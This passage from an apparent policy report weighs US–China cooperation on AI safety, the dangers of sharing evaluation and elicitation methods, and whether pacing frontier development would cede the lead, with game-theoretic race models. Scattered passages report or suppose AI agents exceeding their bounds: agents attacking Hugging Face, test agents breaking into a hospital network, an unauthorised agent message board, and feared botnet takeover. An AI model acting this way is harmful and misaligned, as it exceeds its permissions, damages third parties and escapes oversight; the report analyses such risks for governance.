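| Infrastructure | Software and computing power for safety research | The rival uses them to build stronger models, or tampers with them |
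| Evaluations | Tests of what models can do and how they behave | The rival learns how to get more out of its own models, or learns military secrets |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't advise against cooperating on the harder two. They base these judgements on the nature of the work, not on measurements, and don't consider the benefits of cooperation. Protocols are low-risk partly because they mostly record what both sides already know, so sharing them may not teach either side much.

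An incident warning can be both safe to share and useful. Suppose an American company is testing AI agents, and they break into a Chinese hospital's network. The American government sends China a notice that gives the time of the break-in, the internet addresses the agents used and the systems they reached, and confirms that the company has shut the agents down. The hospital can then block those addresses and check whether the agents altered any patient records, and Chinese officials have some reason not to treat the break-in as an attack.

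The notice doesn't describe how the company trained its model, so it wouldn't help anyone build a stronger one. China would learn that the company has agents capable of such a break-in, but the hospital's records might show that anyway. If the agents used an unknown software flaw, the Americans should leave out the details until there is a fix. The remaining danger is that a government could order an attack and then describe it as an accident. Chinese investigators could compare the notice with the hospital's records, but those wouldn't reveal anyone's intentions.

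Governments could prepare for such a case without exchanging secrets. Bucknall and colleagues suggest agreeing on what counts as an AI incident, how serious it must be before anyone has to report it, and what information should go to whom. Those are most of the questions the September agreement left open.

Sharing the methods behind a hacking test would be much more dangerous. To find out the most a model can do, testers try different instructions, give it extra tools and let it make many attempts, a process they call elicitation. Any method that works for them also works for an attacker. In a harmless early example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it considerably better at many tasks, and developers have since built that instruction into some reasoning models.

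Suppose American testers find a set of instructions and tools that raises Kimi K3's score on the browser-attack test from 32% to 60%. If they shared it with their Chinese counterparts as a testing method, anyone who obtained it could make a downloaded copy of K3 much better at hacking without further training. Developers could also use the test to measure their models' progress in hacking and train them to improve. Sharing a test for help with biological weapons could be even more dangerous if it showed which steps most beginners fail at.

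Bessent's "best practices" for testing could therefore mean either kind of exchange. The two governments could safely compare who tests a model, how long the testers get and what happens when it fails. They would have to be far more careful with the questions and the elicitation methods. The risk of sharing results is somewhere in between. Britain and the United States published K3's hacking scores without publishing their full methods, and Moonshot could learn from the scores that its model needed attention. Bucknall and colleagues also mention early systems for running tests without revealing the test data, which might eventually let one country test another's model with secret questions.

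Safety training is harder to classify. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer, which makes it both better behaved and more useful. A country that shared a similar advance today would make its rival's products more useful as well as safer, which is the kind of help Trump has refused.

Researchers already share a lot without an agreement between governments. In 2017, Chinese scientists overtook British ones as Americans' most frequent foreign co-authors on AI safety papers, although most American safety papers have no foreign author. Chinese developers can also read OpenAI's public report on the Hugging Face attack. An official channel would be most useful for warnings that can't wait for publication.

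### Two precedents from the Cold War

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An accidental Soviet explosion could have started a war that killed Americans, so the United States benefited from better safeguards on Soviet weapons. Bucknall and colleagues add that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons. This is a counterexample to Trump's rule that a leader shouldn't open anything up.

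The comparison works only for some AI safeguards. A lock on a bomb is separate from the explosive and doesn't make the bomb more powerful. Developers build many AI safeguards into a model through training, and the leader wants to keep its training methods secret. The closest equivalents to a lock are safeguards outside the model, such as software that monitors agents and alerts staff. Bucknall and colleagues think jointly evaluating this software carries less risk than jointly testing the models. A second difference is that governments controlled all the nuclear weapons and could decide to fit the locks. Private companies build most frontier models, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the monitoring.

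The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed them underground. Aditya Sinha explains in a column for The New Indian Express that the treaty covered only tests other countries could detect from a distance. Rivals could therefore make a useful agreement without trusting each other.

Nearly all AI development is underground in this sense. As Sinha puts it, a data centre training its own successor looks the same from the outside as one answering questions about recipes. An incident channel could still work a little like the treaty, because if agents from one country attack computers in the other, the victim can often see the damage and check the warning against it. But a foreign government couldn't have seen the unauthorised message board that OpenAI staff noticed more than a month before the attack. That was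 the more valuable warning, and a rival would have learned of it only if the Americans had volunteered it.

Verification research could make more of this observable. In the Joint Verification Experiment, the Americans and Soviets later worked together on ways to check nuclear tests, and this helped them reach further agreements. Methods for checking how a country uses its AI chips are at an early stage. A joint slowdown would depend on them far more than an incident channel does.

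### Wider arrangements

Allied governments share riskier kinds of safety information with one another than the United States and China are discussing. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which started in November 2024, brought together institutes from countries including the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore, but not China. Its members ran a joint trial of model testing, using software that two of them had built. Bucknall and colleagues consider evaluations one of the areas where cooperation is difficult for rivals. China did take part in the first version of the International AI Safety Report, in May 2024, along with the United States and 28 other countries. That report summarised mostly public research, so neither country had to reveal many secrets to join.

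The signatories of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, promise to share alerts about serious incidents. They also promise outside testing "where appropriate", but the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

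The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Call. Google's and Meta's absence matters less for alerts, because they can already exchange warnings with OpenAI and Anthropic through the Frontier Model Forum. Chinese developers have no such channel, and the Call does little to connect them with their American rivals.

Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States in Miami. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the group to agree on common AI standards at a summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to a Politico story retold by the Greek news site Enikos. He would need American and Chinese approval, and will probably begin with private talks rather than a proposal in Miami.

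## Would slowing down for safety hand the lead to a rival?

If the United States and China can't verify each other's AI development, one could keep going while the other slowed down. Many American opponents of safety rules cite this possibility. Their argument makes three claims, each of which could be wrong: a delay would slow American developers, Chinese developers would carry on and overtake them, and being overtaken would do more harm than the delay prevented.

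In August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg said that any policy that slowed American releases "even by a month" could put American leadership at risk, as Douglas (2026) recounts in *AI: Between Two Monsters*. Politicians of both parties have made similar arguments. Lawfare quotes Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, saying that the way to beat China is to out-innovate it, and Chuck Schumer, the Senate's leading Democrat, warning that a country behind on AI would fall behind everywhere. Lobbyists used the same reasoning to support a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Even Anthropic, which now wants the industry to slow down, argued in May 2026 that democracies must lead in AI.

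### The call to pace the frontier

A total of 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they didn't ask for an immediate slowdown.

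The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later went further, saying that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, 2026). He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

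In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He changed his mind because AI was increasingly building its own successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He believed an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

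Amodei proposed three steps. Developers would admit embedded evaluators, then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) lists the international options Amodei described, from banning certain dangerous uses to limiting how fast AI improves itself. Amodei thought a broad limit on AI development would be much harder to agree on, because a country could gain so much by cheating.

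Altman agreed with the proposal within an hour and Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026). Hassabis also supported it. This agreement among the heads of four competing companies is some evidence that they would accept a limit that bound all of them. But endorsing an essay commits them to little, and the main concrete promise that came with it was to give evaluators access.

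Amodei followed this in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a possible federal law. The law would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and provide for pacing the frontier more generally. He still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI's benefits are large, and he believes developers can build it safely.

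He also defended Anthropic's place near the front of the race. He asks recruits who join because of one of the company's safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best for a leading company but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. His evidence comes from Anthropic's own hiring, so outsiders can't easily tell which effect is larger.

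### Why Trump and the Global Times both objected

David Sacks justified the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan by saying that the United States had to win the race to remain the leading economic and military power. When Kimi K3 topped a coding leaderboard in July 2026, he used the result to argue against regulation and bans on data centres.

Trump rejected Amodei's proposal the day after it appeared. He said the United States was ahead of China and should stay there, because "whoever wins AI wins". He said there could be guardrails, but that critics were warning of things that wouldn't happen. The following day he said the only control AI needed was a strong, smart president. Vice President JD Vance called companies' requests for government regulation a Trojan horse.

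Vance's suspicion has some basis. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Limiting the pace of AI development could protect the leading companies. That is a reason to check who gains from each proposed rule, but the danger could be real even if those companies benefit.

Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Amodei wants tighter chip controls and more action against smuggling and model theft, so to Beijing his plan looks like an attempt to extend the American lead. Trump opposed the same plan because he thought it would endanger that lead.

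### How much delay would the lead pay for?

Amodei accepts part of the race argument, according to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). He thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed more, he warns, those projects could pull ahead, take alignment risks that American companies avoid, and give China the means to dominate democracies militarily.

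A country with a lead in AI can slow down for a limited time before a rival catches up. Suppose American developers are *L* months ahead and slow to a fraction *v* of full speed, while Chinese developers continue at full speed. The lead runs out after *L*/(1 − *v*) months, so a three-month lead lasts six months at half speed and a year at three-quarters speed. In both cases, American developers end up three months behind where they would otherwise have been, but the smaller slowdown spreads that delay over a longer period.

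How long the leader could slow down without losing its lead depends on how one measures that lead. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a larger gap in hacking ability. ChinaTalk cites another Epoch estimate, that Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average, and adds a personal estimate of two more months to account for American models that companies haven't released.

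| Estimate | Lead | How long it lasts at half speed | At three-quarters speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general benchmarks | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking | 6–7 months | 12–14 months | 24–28 months |
| Epoch AI, average by release date | 7 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| ChinaTalk, including unreleased models | 9 months | 18 months | 36 months |

None of these leads is long enough to allow the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for. This helps explain why he combines pacing with stricter chip controls and better security, which he believes could widen the American lead over the next three to five years.

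The first two estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, so they only approximate the gap between China and the United States. The best open-weight model is Chinese, but a Chinese company could have a stronger closed one. The two estimates also measure different abilities. Raschka used scores on a broad set of tests, while Epoch looked only at hacking, and how far a developer is behind can differ between the two. Comparisons of hacking ability will become harder to interpret now that Moonshot deliberately limits that ability in its models.

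Neither estimate covers unreleased models, and American developers tend to hold models back longer than Chinese developers do, according to ChinaTalk. The true lead may therefore be longer than estimated, unless a Chinese developer secretly has a strong model. To apply Amodei's rule, a government would need to know how good both countries' unreleased models are, but companies guard that information closely and have little reason to give it to a foreign government.

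### Would Chinese developers keep the same speed?

The budget assumes that China's progress doesn't depend on America's, but ChinaTalk argues that it does, because Chinese developers benefit from following close behind. They can distill American models, and they can buy training materials for much less than American companies paid a few months earlier.

According to the Institute for Progress, the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. On past trends, that should put them about 13 months ahead, but distillation seems to close about half of that gap. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would also have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change.

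A delayed release doesn't slow the company's internal development of stronger models, though, so it wouldn't address the risk that worries Amodei most. Limiting the computing power companies use for research would address that risk. ChinaTalk expects the United States would lose part of its lead this way but probably not all of it, since each further gain in capability takes a multiple of the previous computing power. A company that gave up half its chips would lose much less than half its progress.

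American companies are also trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. If the measures keep working, the American lead should grow. But Chinese developers would also depend less on American releases, so an American slowdown would slow them less.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the length of the American lead matters less than the computing power behind it. He puts the overall American advantage in computing power at about nine to one, and the leading American developer's advantage over a Chinese counterpart at about 3.5 to one. He estimates that a 3.5-to-one advantage makes research about 1.9 times as fast when the two developers have equally good models. On that estimate, the American developer could slow to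 roughly half speed and still keep up. The square-root rule in Gan's model gives nearly the same answer, since √3.5 is about 1.87.

Pacing may also delay progress less than it seems to. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months, so steadier work might be no slower overall. It would also leave time to protect models against theft, which could quickly erase a lead.

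Parrack's conclusion depends heavily on his estimates of computing power, which are hard to compare with the 16-to-one figure. He also considers two scenarios that would make a slowdown riskier. Export controls could fail, or China could pool its companies' chips in one project while American companies kept theirs separate. Still, both analyses are good reasons to doubt that China gains a month for every month the United States delays.

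### Is there a race to win?

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, accepts that AI raises national security problems but denies that removing safety rules solves them. He disputes three assumptions that the case for removing them depends on: that the extra speed would produce a lasting lead, that safety rules slow companies down a lot, and that being ahead makes a country safer. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a country that gives up safety rules for speed may soon lose any lead it gained.

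The best reply is that leads may not stay short-lived. If AI automates AI research, the first developer to achieve this could keep widening its lead, and a few months' head start might then matter a great deal. Nobody knows whether this will happen, but the same possibility made Amodei and his colleagues want to slow down. It would be inconsistent to cite it as a reason for slowing down but ignore it when judging how much a lead is worth.

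Abiri's argument is stronger on the burden of rules, at least modest ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that the main American proposals, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, mostly require the largest companies to disclose information. Publishing a safety framework takes little of a frontier developer's time. A limit on research speed would be a much greater burden, so evidence about disclosure laws doesn't show that developers could easily absorb one.

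A different criticism is that the race is largely fictional. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence of Beijing racing to build superintelligence, and that American talk of a race could help to start one. Some of that talk came from people with a commercial interest. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, attended Trump's 2025 inauguration and the next day ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America "Must Win the AI War".

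China's registers of AI models and services also look more like the record of a market than of a central plan, since they list products that companies offer to the public. But they wouldn't list a secret or military project, so they can't rule one out.

American developers could lose their lead to Chinese companies even if Beijing had no plan to overtake them. In 2025, Alibaba's chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026). The Chinese government has also become more involved since Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote, and its draft export controls suggest that it now sees the strongest models as national assets. The race may have begun partly as a narrative and become more real because people acted on it.

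Bauschard agrees that the United States shouldn't stop while China continues, but asks what Amodei means by a lead. One country could have the best model for mathematics while the other has more AI in its factories and weapons. A better model isn't enough to produce drones, because an army also needs minerals, factories, energy and trained people. This is a strong objection to the claim that a small Chinese lead would bring military domination. The objection is weaker for cyberattacks, because a model can find and exploit a new software flaw without a factory.

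### When would two rivals both pause?

Roussel and colleagues ask when the race argument fails. In their model, two states are trying to build superintelligence, and each chooses to race or to pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which would be a catastrophe for both sides. A state that pauses removes this risk from its own AI but is less likely to win against a rival that races.

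A safe win is worth 1, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe is worth −*C*. This is the main change from Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a disaster was never worse than losing to the bitterest enemy. If both states make the same choice, a leader that is ahead by Δ wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/*σ*)),

where *σ* measures uncertainty about the technology.

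Suppose the two states are level, the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and uncertainty is low (*σ* = 0.1). If both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. A state that races against a pausing rival wins 82% of the time, which is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). If a state expects its rival to pause, it therefore does better by pausing too when *C* is above about 1.6. If it expects its rival to race, it will pause only when *C* is above about 8.9.

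Four outcomes are possible:

- In Preemption, both states race, because each fears losing more than it fears a catastrophe.
- In Trust, each state will pause if it expects the other to pause, and race if it expects the other to race.
- In Safe Harmony, both pause because racing has become too dangerous.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake it.

The table gives the values of *C* that lead to each outcome, calculated from the model's formulas.

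| Situation | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level, *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 | Below 1.6 | 1.6–8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| More uncertainty (*σ* = 0.2) | Below 0.8 | 0.8–2.2 | Never | Above 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage (*W* = 0.7) | Below 0.8 | 0.8–5.9 | Never | Above 5.9 |
| Leader ahead by 0.2 | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4–3.6 | Above 3.6 |

States are more willing to pause when they fear a catastrophe more, are less certain that anyone can build superintelligence, or expect to lose less if the other side wins. Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI wins" implies that this loss would be as large as possible, but some researchers think it would be smaller. *Against Racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions whether the winner could completely dominate the losers, and Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that the most popular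 model in one coding tool changed nearly every month in 2025.

A larger lead makes the leader more willing to pause but the laggard less willing. In the first row, a state will pause while its rival races only if *C* is above 8.9, but a leader that is 0.2 ahead needs only 1.4. A state will join a pause at 1.6 when the two are level, but only at 3.6 when it is 0.2 behind, because racing is its best chance of catching up.

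The New Indian Express describes Amodei's September essay as a plan for Subversion, since he expects the laggard to keep going and wants chip controls to stop it from catching up. In the model, chip controls could make it safer for American companies to slow down first but harder to get China to join them later. A greater fear of losing control would bring China in.

Roussel and colleagues think fear of an AI catastrophe is rising. They cite open letters, opinion polls, Biden's order on AI safety and the institutes that governments set up in 2023 and 2024. Much of this evidence comes from the United States and Britain, whose governments have since dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. Trump has also revoked Biden's order. None of the evidence shows how much China's leaders worry about a catastrophe, although Xi has begun to mention loss of control over AI.

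The model also assumes that states lose fairly little by pausing, because when both pause, one of them still goes on to win safely. The results therefore apply to a temporary delay and not to a permanent ban, which would give up the prize. Two of the paper's seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

Another simplification, which works in the opposite direction, is that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe in this model, as in most of the others. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* shows that if a loser's AI could cause one too, pausing together can become the only stable outcome over a wide range of risks. That assumption may be closer to reality, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before anyone had won the race.
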